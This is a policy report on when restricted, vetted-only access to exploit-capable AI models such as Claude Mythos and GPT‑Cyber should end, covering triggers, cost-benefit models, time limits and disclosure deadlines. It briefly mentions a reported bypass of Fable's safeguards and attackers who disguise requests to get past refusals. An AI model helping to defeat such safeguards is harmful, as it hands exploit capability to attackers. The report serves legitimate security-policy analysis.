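# Criteria for ending a defender-only period of AI cyber capability

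## What a defender-only period is and what counts as its end

A defender-only period is the time when an AI model's advanced cyber capability is available only to vetted defenders. Cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in software and use them to break into systems. A vetted defender is a person or organisation whose identity and purpose the model's developer has checked. The practice took hold in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, began withholding their most cyber-capable models from the general public and offering them to software makers, security firms and operators of critical infrastructure. With early access, the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and power grids can fix the worst flaws before criminals have a comparable tool.

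A defender-only period makes sense mainly as a temporary arrangement, because most people who have a computer system to defend are not on any list of vetted users, and rival developers will not wait. A trigger is a stated condition that ends the period, or one stage of it, once met. It could be a date, the release of a freely downloadable model with the same skills, or a measured improvement in software security. "The end" can mean several events, so two people arguing over the right trigger may have different ones in mind.

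### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something the owner never meant to allow, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is a working method for using the flaw, usually a piece of code. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it only works once the people who run the software install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has a patch ready. Zero-days can last for years. The US National Security Agency used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows from at least 2012, and Microsoft didn't patch it until 2017.

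Security teams sort vulnerabilities by severity, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System's scale of 0 to 10. The score combines how easily an attacker can reach the flaw with how much damage would follow. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. The basic score does not reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. The restricted models of 2026 are closed, meaning that they run under their developers' control, and vetting is possible only because of that control.

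Almost every step in finding and fixing a flaw is also a step towards exploiting it. A researcher or a model traces how outside data travels through a program and looks for a place where the programmer's assumptions fail. Confirming a suspected flaw usually means building an input that triggers it, which is already a good part of an exploit. Judging how urgent the flaw is means seeing how far an attacker could get with it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, gives the example of researchers who test a server's defences by trying to break into it. Even releasing a patch can help attackers, since anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the flaw was.

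A developer therefore cannot sort requests by their wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to patch the code or from someone about to attack whoever runs it. Training does not separate the two uses very well either. In June 2026 OpenAI updated GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version of its GPT‑5.5 model for security work, and presented it as its strongest model yet for finding and helping to patch vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the updated model scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, against 25.95% for ordinary GPT‑5.5. The cyber version also refuses less, which may explain some of the gap, but greater skill and fewer refusals would both help an attacker.

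### How the two main programmes began

OpenAI moved first, launching a modest program called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a model for programming work. Individuals who verified their identity met fewer refusals on security tasks, and a small invited group could ask for more permissive models. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in usage credits for defensive work. It mainly wanted to fix a problem with its safeguards, which were meant to stop criminals but kept blocking honest security researchers. It also expected that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and it wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

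Anthropic's programme began with a more drastic step on 7 April 2026, when the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic claimed the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, better than all but the most skilled human researchers, and that the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) recounted that Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available because attackers could exploit it. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as a head start for the defenders of infrastructure that billions of people depend on.

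Anthropic counts about 50 initial partners, though press reports at the time put the number at 40 or slightly more. On 2 June it added about 150 more in more than 15 countries, with power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware better represented than before. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that partners were selected because a successful attack on the code of any one of them could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

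OpenAI responded to Glasswing within a week by offering GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to the highest tiers of its own access scheme. According to an AFP report in The Standard, OpenAI said the scheme covered thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and objected to the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) records the limited preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in May. The full release followed in June under a broader programme named Daybreak, which also let security companies build an OpenAI model into their products so that their customers could benefit without direct access to the model.

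In August OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer blocks for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trains specially for vulnerability research and exploit development. Both require approval, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists the controls: identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber on 5 November to selected Red customers, and to the rest over the following weeks. OpenAI rated it Critical for cyber risk, the top level of its safety framework, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, and researchers had already used it to build working exploits for hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel.

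Anthropic and OpenAI want much the same thing in the short run, but their stated purposes imply different endings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gives the goal as securing critical software before more capable AI models can be used to attack it. In June, the company roughly estimated its lead, saying it expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's goal therefore has a deadline, which implies an end to the defender-only period. OpenAI's purpose is closer to a licensing system, in which trustworthy users get more access by proving who they are. Neither its February launch text nor its June text on Daybreak names a condition for ending the vetting, and nothing in the purpose requires one, so the vetting could continue indefinitely.

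Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. According to a notice of 6 October on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's launch page, it is transferring existing members to the "Specialized Access" tier of an enlarged Cyber Verification Program. This programme has three tiers and covers the company's most capable models, including new ones as they appear. Unlike a project to fix critical software before a deadline, a standing programme that keeps adding new models has no natural end date, even if every model in it is eventually released to the public.

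### Three levels of access

The idea behind these programmes predates them. A three-level policy framework from June 2025 named it "differential access", meaning that developers shape who gets an AI system's cyber capabilities to give defenders an advantage over attackers.

Under *promote access*, which suits low-risk capabilities, the developer spreads a capability as widely as it can through open models, public trials or subsidies. Under *manage access*, the developer sorts users into tiers. In the framework's worked example, makers of operating systems and large security vendors get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vetted firms and researchers may use it to build a proof-of-concept exploit but not a detailed plan of attack on a named target. Everyone else gets a model whose dual-use functions are blocked. Under *deny by default*, only a select few defenders get access, and in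 the extreme case only the developer and governments do. Other organisations might still receive a service, such as a simulated attack on their own systems. This level is for capabilities that would give a small criminal group the reach of a nation state.

On this scale, Glasswing began close to "deny by default". Daybreak Blue and Red and Anthropic's three-tier programme from October fit "manage access" almost exactly.

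To choose a level, the developer scores the model in each area of cyber skill from 0 (no skill) through 4 (expert) to 6 (a well-resourced nation state). It then weighs the highest score against each defender's maturity, which is the ability to hold and use the tool safely, and criticality, which is how much depends on that defender.

The framework outlines most of the triggers now discussed for moving from one level to the next, though in scattered remarks. Developers should keep reassessing the tiers, and more defenders could be given access as existing vulnerabilities get fixed and the field matures. Where open models already match a closed one, its developer may prefer to promote access. Safeguards or further training might make a dangerous model safe enough for public release. The framework also includes suggestions that large software makers could have a customary 90-day window with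 new tools, and that companies hold regular checkpoints and set up a review board.

None of these criteria comes with a number except the 90-day window, which describes early access for software makers rather than a deadline for opening the model to everyone. The framework leaves each developer to decide how many flaws must be fixed, how closely the open model must match, and on what tasks. That is reasonable for a first attempt that presents itself as a starting point. The framework's "trigger points" are capability thresholds at which restrictions begin, rather than end.

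The basic rule calls for more restriction as capability rises, and a trained model does not become less capable over time. If anything, its score goes up as other people build better tools around it. A developer who looked only at that score would never have a reason to loosen restrictions. The reasons have to come from what other models can do, how well the world's software has been hardened, or how good the safeguards are. The framework does include the harm of waiting too long, under the term "offensive overhang", in which defenders go without the capability while hostile states or thieves acquire it some other way, so the defenders are worse prepared when the attack comes.

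### Four events that get called the end

*Full general release* means that anyone may use the advanced cyber capability itself, without vetting. It is the only one of the four events that removes the restriction completely. Neither company has promised this. OpenAI said in April that it wanted its tools as widely available as possible "while preventing misuse". Anthropic said in June that it was working as quickly as it could towards general access to Mythos-level capabilities, but only with safeguards strong enough to stop misuse of the cyber functions. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed such safeguards.

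Anthropic is describing a *guarded general release*, in which anyone may use the model but safeguards block its advanced cyber functions. A developer will probably call this "general availability" in its press release, which is accurate for most customers because they can still get all the help they want with work such as spreadsheets or legal briefs.

Another possible end is *vetted access that widens until most defenders have it*, which wouldn't require a public release. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will likely need the most advanced cyber tools. It had about 200 partners, which is at most one in a thousand of those, even if "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000.

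The ratio somewhat understates the protection Anthropic's programme provides, because many of the partners maintain code that a great many other organisations rely on, and one repaired library protects everyone who installs the new version. But critics and regulators can see the number of members most easily, and anyone who claims that "most defenders" have access will have to say whether that means most organisations, most of the important ones, or most of the world's running software. Widening access also adds risk, because each new member is another account to steal and another identity to fake. A programme with several hundred thousand users might leak enough to amount to an unannounced general release.

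The last event is *loss of exclusivity*, in which people outside the vetted group get the capability from another source. No participating developer decides this. It could happen through an open-weight model, a rival that sells without safeguards, theft, or a state that builds its own. Shao reports that Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, through a scheme called Fairwind. If Argon is as good as Anthropic's best model, Anthropic has lost a commercial distinction, but because Google also vets its users, defenders as a group keep their lead until someone offers the same capability to unvetted users.

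Loss of exclusivity differs from the other endings because it ends the defenders' advantage, while the restriction on access can continue. A developer could keep vetting its users for years after attackers had an equivalent tool, and the people still waiting for access would then be mostly honest, such as small hospitals, volunteers who maintain software libraries, and researchers without an employer. By the definition at the start of this section, the defender-only period would still be running, but it would no longer do any good. A rule for ending the period therefore has to account for both the restriction and the lead it was meant to protect.

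The claim that a defender-only period has ended also applies only to a particular model or, better, a particular level of skill, since the period can end for one level while the next is still restricted. GPT‑6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cyber model of the year, and a new release does not end the restrictions on its predecessor. When GPT‑5.6‑Cyber came out in August, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber stayed in Daybreak Red beside it.

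### A model anyone can buy

GPT‑5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model on which OpenAI built GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, makes a good test. Anyone can use it. OpenAI measured how often its models complete a set of sensitive security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, getting round a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives the results:

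| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

The defender-only period has not ended for this generation of model, because a member of the public still gets almost nothing on the requests that the restriction exists for, while a vetted Red customer gets almost everything. The public does now have the model, and public models already do a fair amount of defence. Anthropic's Claude Security, for instance, uses the company's public models to scan code and suggest patches. The stage in which the public could not use the model at all has therefore ended, but the restriction still applies to some of the model's functions.

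The second row of the table shows that Blue users get only half a percentage point more than ordinary users, even though they have passed OpenAI's checks and OpenAI has switched off its outer screening for them. The gain is small because the model is trained to decline most of these requests. So for the most advanced functions, the vetted group is Daybreak Red alone. Anyone claiming that access had widened to most defenders would need to count Red members, since a figure for Daybreak as a whole could be badly misleading.

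These are OpenAI's own numbers, which TechRadar could not verify, and they measure how a model responds to plain requests. A determined attacker will disguise the request. If disguised requests get past the safeguards, a guarded release gives the capability to people willing to break the rules and withholds it from those who follow them, which puts defenders behind attackers. If the safeguards hold, they still hinder honest outsiders. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue closes the gap that had left staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unable to use frontier models while they dealt with a break-in.

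How far a guarded release falls short of ending the defender-only period therefore depends on how much the blocked functions matter to honest users. A programmer who wants new code reviewed may hardly notice the restrictions. A maintainer with four hundred reported flaws and one free evening wants to know which of them an attacker could use, and the surest way to find out is to build the exploit. The period has not ended for that maintainer unless someone has vetted them for access to the blocked functions.

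## What an ending rule has to get right

While a developer keeps a cyber-capable model from the public, some attackers and some defenders go without it. A sensible rule ends the defender-only period when the harm from excluding those defenders exceeds the harm prevented by excluding the attackers. Nobody can measure either harm directly, so any rule has to rely on something easier to observe, which people with a stake in the decision will try to influence.

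### What waiting buys

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, answered a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI models away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely. Toner thought this would fail because once one developer reaches a given level of capability, the cost of copying it falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later, so a ban would have to cover ever more people and machines. She suggested treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

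*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), published on the national-security site Lawfare, defines the buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability (one that serves both attack and defence) and its wide availability. Toner's buffer starts earlier, once experts can clearly forecast the capability, so society can lengthen it by forecasting better as well as by delaying release. Much of the preparation, such as training power-company staff or planning how to recover from a large attack, doesn't require a restricted model. A defender-only period covers only the part of the buffer when a working model exists and its developer limits who may use it.

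Defenders need a lead because their job takes longer. They have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) built a game around this difference. When both sides upgraded at the same time from GPT‑4o, a 2024 model, to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses barely changed. When only the defender had Mythos for the first 24 weeks, the frequency was 0.27. Landolt and colleagues do not present 24 weeks as a precise figure. Five AI-simulated experts estimated the success rates behind it, and the attacker in the game cannot get a comparable model elsewhere during that period.

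Real attackers do have other sources. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts a window as a success only if a defender has protection in place before the attacker finds a substitute and before the public release. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. A defender who needs two years on average (μ = 0.5), facing an attacker who needs three months (λ = 4), has an 11% chance in a one-year window. Making the window endless adds almost nothing, because the attacker nearly always gets there first. With Commey's baseline values, under which the defender needs about five months and the attacker about a year, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time.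 All these inputs are illustrative, but the length of a window clearly says little about its value unless someone knows how fast each side moves.

Defenders can also waste the time. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine. They recall that China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but too few of its elderly people got vaccinated, and its vaccines were weaker than the Western ones. Many died when the restrictions ended. The equivalent in security would be vetted firms finding thousands of flaws while hospitals install few of the patches. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment applied patches at least monthly. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* criticises the US government for putting limits on models ahead of help for the operators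 of critical infrastructure.

### What waiting costs

Ee and Kraprayoon name three drawbacks of managed access. It divides defenders into those with access and those without, delays the model's other benefits, and makes developers' claims hard to check.

The excluded defenders matter most for security, and not all of them are small. CISA, the agency that helps protect US civilian networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, two months after the launch, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). IAPS noted that the initial Glasswing group seemed to lack the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Governments outside the US have even less assurance of access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee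 a country the best models in a crisis.

A locked-down model may also slow the invention of new defences because it excludes academic researchers. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe points out that professors and graduate students did the foundational work on fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs until it fails.

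OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* suggests that defenders who join later still find flaws worth fixing. The EU's cyber agency used the company's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have published fixes. Poland's national response team used them to help find six more in the operating system of MikroTik routers, and confirmed that the maker's patches stopped attacks the team had already observed. However, OpenAI chose to publicise these successes, and a national agency has skills that a rural hospital lacks.

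A developer can reduce this drawback without widening access to the model. Anthropic at first kept Glasswing findings inside the programme, then allowed partners to share them with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, under the usual rules of responsible disclosure. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports critics' objection that 40 to 50 organisations still see the results before everyone else.

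The delayed benefits depend on how much of the model the developer withholds. Between April and June 2026, nobody outside the vetted group could use a Mythos-level model for anything, including work unrelated to security. Anthropic then released Fable, which it presented as a Mythos-level model with guardrails. This ended most of the delay, except for security work. Two writers at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tried Fable on such work and quickly ran into its restrictions.

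The same two writers had never used Mythos and relied on press coverage and what Glasswing partners told them. IAPS observes that most published evaluations of such models rest mainly on the developer's own reporting. One exception is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos itself and saw it complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. But an evaluator needs the developer's permission to run such tests, and the developer may be selling the restricted access that the tests could show to be unnecessary.

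### Is another month worth it?

A short inequality can show how these gains and costs interact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Waiting another month is worthwhile when

(1 − s) × k × x > s × k × y + b

Here s is the share of dangerous attackers who already have comparable tools, x is present exposure, or how much an attacker with such tools could break into today, and k is the harm per unit of exposure. The variable y is the exposure that excluded defenders could remove if they had access, and b is any other benefit the public loses.

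The left side is the harm that the restriction prevents, which comes only from attackers who lack comparable tools. The right side is the harm that attackers who have such tools do through flaws that excluded defenders would have fixed, plus the other lost benefits.

Suppose k = 1, y = 40 and b = 10. Early in a period, one dangerous attacker in five has the tools and exposure is 100. The left side is 0.8 × 100 = 80 and the right side is 0.2 × 40 + 10 = 18, so the developer should wait. Later, four in five have the tools and repairs have cut exposure to 60. The left side is now 0.2 × 60 = 12 and the right side is 0.8 × 40 + 10 = 42, so the developer should release.

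Only the spread of tools changes the answer in this example. If the tools spread and s rises to 0.8 but exposure stays at 100, the comparison is 20 against 42, which still favors release. If repairs cut exposure to 60 but s stays at 0.2, the comparison is 48 against 18, which still favors waiting. With exposure at 100, the answer switches from waiting to release when s reaches about 0.64.

Much of the argument over restrictions is about the values of these terms. If open-weight models already give attackers adequate tools, as some people claim, s is close to 1 and waiting achieves almost nothing. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues for equipping as many defenders as possible even if some attackers also gain access, which in effect assumes that y is large. Estimates of s are imprecise even for China, the most closely watched rival. CSIS's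 *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments suggest China either already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year.

The inequality leaves out a good deal:

- Attackers differ. Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, who can steal or build a substitute, from opportunists, who use whatever is public. If a few intelligence agencies have the tools and thousands of petty criminals do not, s is tiny by headcount and may be large by the harm each group could do.
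- Excluded defenders find substitutes as well. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in, Commey recounts, the staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Better open models therefore shrink the cost of exclusion even as they raise s.
- Access does not fix anything until someone installs a patch, so y may be much smaller in practice than on paper. It must also shrink as x does, because nobody can remove exposure that has already gone.

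The most serious omission is that the inequality covers one month at a time and doesn't count the benefit of repairs. Waiting prevents harm permanently only if exposure falls before release. Suppose the vetted defenders fix nothing. Exposure stays at 100, and as long as s stays at 0.2, the calculation favors waiting every month. The flaws will still be there at release, so the waiting will mostly have postponed the harm.

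### Which term each trigger follows

Four of the five main candidates for ending the period each follow one term of the inequality, and a fixed date follows none.

| Trigger | Term | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model reaches parity with the restricted one | s | More attackers have comparable tools |
| Defenders clear the backlog of critical flaws | x | Fewer known flaws remain open |
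| Measured exploitability falls | x | Attacks on the tested systems fail more often or cost more |
| Safeguards become strong enough | k | The released model gives an attacker less help |
| A fixed date arrives | None | The total wait has a limit |

The entry for safeguards needs a qualification, because safeguards on one model don't affect attackers who use another and so lower k only on the left side of the inequality. They may also block some of the work that excluded defenders wanted to do. In the early case above, if the safeguards leave defensive work alone, they have to prevent more than about 78% of the harm, which brings the left side from 80 to below 18. If they block all defensive work, they have to prevent more than about 88%, which brings it below 10.

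None of the five triggers measures y or b. A rule built from the first four would track the danger closely but could miss growing harm to the people it keeps out. The fifth, a date, limits how long that harm can accumulate.

### Releasing too early and releasing too late

Releasing a model too early equips attackers while the flaws are still open. How much of this error a developer can undo depends on the form of the release. If the developer hosts the model, it can switch it off. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts that in June 2026 Amazon told White House officials about a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government barred all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*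 (Moon, 2026) reports that by 27 June Anthropic was restoring Mythos to selected organisations with the government's permission. Switching a model off stops people from building more exploits with it, but they keep the ones they have already built.

A developer cannot switch off software that other people have downloaded. On 26 November 2026 the security company ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, an AI-driven tool for testing defences, because attackers were using it. Three days earlier the Shadowserver Foundation had counted more than 4,200 servers running tools of this type, about 6% of them linked to CyberStrikeAI, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework*. ThreatBook's withdrawal did not delete the copies on those roughly 250 servers, some of which may belong to honest testers.

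The harm from releasing a model too late is harder to see. If criminals break into a hospital through a flaw that its own contractor could have found with the restricted model, it looks like any other breach, and nobody traces it to the delay. A disaster after an early release would be easy to blame on the release. The people responsible for the decision will therefore tend to fear releasing too early more than too late, even when waiting does more harm. Some of that caution makes sense before publishing a model's weights, which is permanent, but less so before opening a hosted model, which the developer can close again.

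### When the measure becomes the target

Commey lists six quantities that a release decision needs but nobody has measured. They include how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute and how long defenders need to turn access into working protection. A trigger has to use a stand-in for such quantities, such as a test score or a count of open flaws.

Proxy measures become less reliable once a decision depends on them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

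Suppose the period ends when no critical flaws remain open. Someone who wants an early release can argue a flaw's severity score down from 9.0 to 8.9, which takes it off the critical list without making it any harder to exploit. Someone who wants to prolong the restriction can argue borderline scores up. Even if nobody cheats, repair teams will work on the flaws that count towards the target and neglect the rest, so the count will improve faster than security does.

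### Four tests for a trigger

These problems lead to four questions to ask of any proposed trigger.

1. Does it track the risk? A good trigger moves when a term in the inequality moves and stays put otherwise. It should also keep doing so after everyone knows that the release depends on it.

2. Can an outsider verify it? Someone with no commercial stake should be able to repeat the measurement, or at least inspect the data behind it. Otherwise the developer both sets the restriction and certifies that it is still necessary.

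3. Who gains by gaming it? Commey observes that restricted access protects a developer's subscription revenue and its hold over users whether or not it improves security, so some developers will want the trigger to fire late. Others may want it early, because a widely used open model can undercut a competitor while the victims of misuse bear the cost. Governments have interests too. The Stimson Center raises the possibility that officials could use access restrictions as political leverage over the industry.

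4. Must it eventually fire? If a trigger waits for exposure to fall and exposure never falls far enough, a temporary measure becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should. A rule that combines several conditions can make up for the weakness of one of them, but if it requires all of them at once, a single stalled condition is enough to keep the model restricted.

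## Fixed time limits

A date is the simplest trigger to write down, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has put one on its restricted models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the newest Mythos model, gives no end date. An older notice on the page includes "a goal of opening up more broadly in the future" for Mythos 5. Both companies have accepted dates for other commitments. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they and SpaceX, Google, Meta and Nvidia have agreed with the Trump administration to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

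### What a time limit has to specify

Besides a length, such as six months, a usable rule needs to specify when the period starts, what can pause it, what the developer must release when it ends, and who may extend it.

A fixed time limit could start when the developer finishes training the model, when it announces the model, or when the first outside defender gets access. For Mythos Preview the last two happened on the same day, 7 April 2026, so a six-month limit would have run until 7 October either way. But the 150 or so organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June would have had at most 127 of the 183 days, and CISA, which got full access around 10 June, would have had about 119. Starting the limit when the last important defender gets access would be fairer to them, but a developer could then prevent it from ever starting by withholding access from one of them.

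Interruptions are a smaller problem. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that the US export controls that led Anthropic to disable Mythos took effect on 12 June. Defenders lost about 15 days of access. If the rule pauses the clock during an outage, a six-month limit that began with Mythos 5 on 9 June would end on 24 December instead of 9 December. The rule should name the events that pause the clock, because otherwise the power to pause could be used to extend the limit for any reason.

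What the developer has to release matters more than either of these. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes Fable 5, launched on 9 June, as the company's first Mythos-class model for general users. If a rule had required "a Mythos-class model" to be generally available by 7 October, Anthropic would have met it almost four months early while still blocking the advanced cyber functions. A time limit therefore has to specify whether it ends in full or guarded general release, and it should name the capability rather than the product.

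### Hard expiry, renewal and review

The power to extend divides time limits into three types that people often lump together as "deadlines".

| Type | Who can prolong the restriction | If nobody acts by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Hard expiry | Nobody | The restriction ends |
| Expiry with renewal | A named body, for stated reasons | The restriction ends |
| Review date | Whoever already runs the restriction | The restriction continues |

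The important difference between a renewable limit and a review date is who has to make the case. People who want to keep the restriction have to argue for it again when a renewable limit expires, while at a review date people who want to end it have to argue for that, usually to the company that imposed it. A developer that promises to "revisit the question in six months" has committed only to discussing the restriction. The checkpoints in the 2025 differential-access framework are also review dates.

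A hard expiry is the only one of the three that guarantees an end, but the date can fall at a very bad time. Vetted defenders might find a critical flaw in a widely used operating system two days before the date, with no patch ready. A renewable limit allows a short extension in that case, but the period's end then depends on how readily the named body grants extensions. The US Congress gave Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance power from 2001, an end date of 31 December 2005, then extended it repeatedly before finally letting it lapse in March 2020.

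### The 30 days in the June executive order

The best-known number in this debate, up to 30 days, comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order required federal agencies to design a voluntary framework, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the framework, a developer may ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber skills pass a classified threshold. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order creates no mandatory licence.

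These 30 days end when trusted partners get access, and public release comes later, if at all. The window is the start of a defender-only period, when the government is the only outside user. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, notes that the order envisages a release to trusted partners next, rather than an immediate public one. The order sets no time limit on that second stage. Press accounts tend not to distinguish release to partners from release to the public. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, for example, describes labs being asked to submit their most powerful models 30 days before releasing them.

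Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that 30 days is the maximum length of access, and that a developer need not hold a model back until federal evaluators have finished. The window is therefore not a precedent for a fixed date on full general release.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the final time limit as a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation factions. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

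The agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework and its classified test. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October the public still did not know which models it covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

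The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards and that the US standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell which models qualify for a 30-day window, so they cannot check whether one has opened or closed.

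The government has also held a model back without using the official window. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT‑5.6 as a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to open it to everyone and could promise general availability only "as fast as we can". The Center for American Progress, which regards such requests as de facto licensing, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The hold lasted about 12 days, less than half the length of the official window, but OpenAI's customers could not know on 26 June how long it would last.

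### Why deadlines work for single flaws

Security researchers have used disclosure deadlines for decades. A researcher who reports a flaw privately has little power to make the vendor fix it, and the vendor may leave its customers exposed for years. Publishing the flaw immediately would help attackers. As a compromise, the researcher tells the vendor the date on which they will publish the details, whether or not a patch exists.

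Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor ships a patch in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. A vendor that is nearly ready can get a 14-day grace period. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. Since July 2025 the team has been trying out an early notice, published about a week after it reports a flaw to the vendor, listing the vendor, the product and the date when the 90 days run out.

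CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes a flaw 45 days after it is first reported, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier if attackers are exploiting the flaw, or later in unusual cases, such as when the fix requires changing a technical standard.

Both policies depend on the vendor being unable to veto the disclosure date. If the vendor stalls, the details come out anyway and customers blame the vendor. Google reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix Project Zero's findings in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Deadlines may not explain all of that improvement, since large vendors were also getting better at patching for other reasons.

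### Thousands of maintainers and one release date

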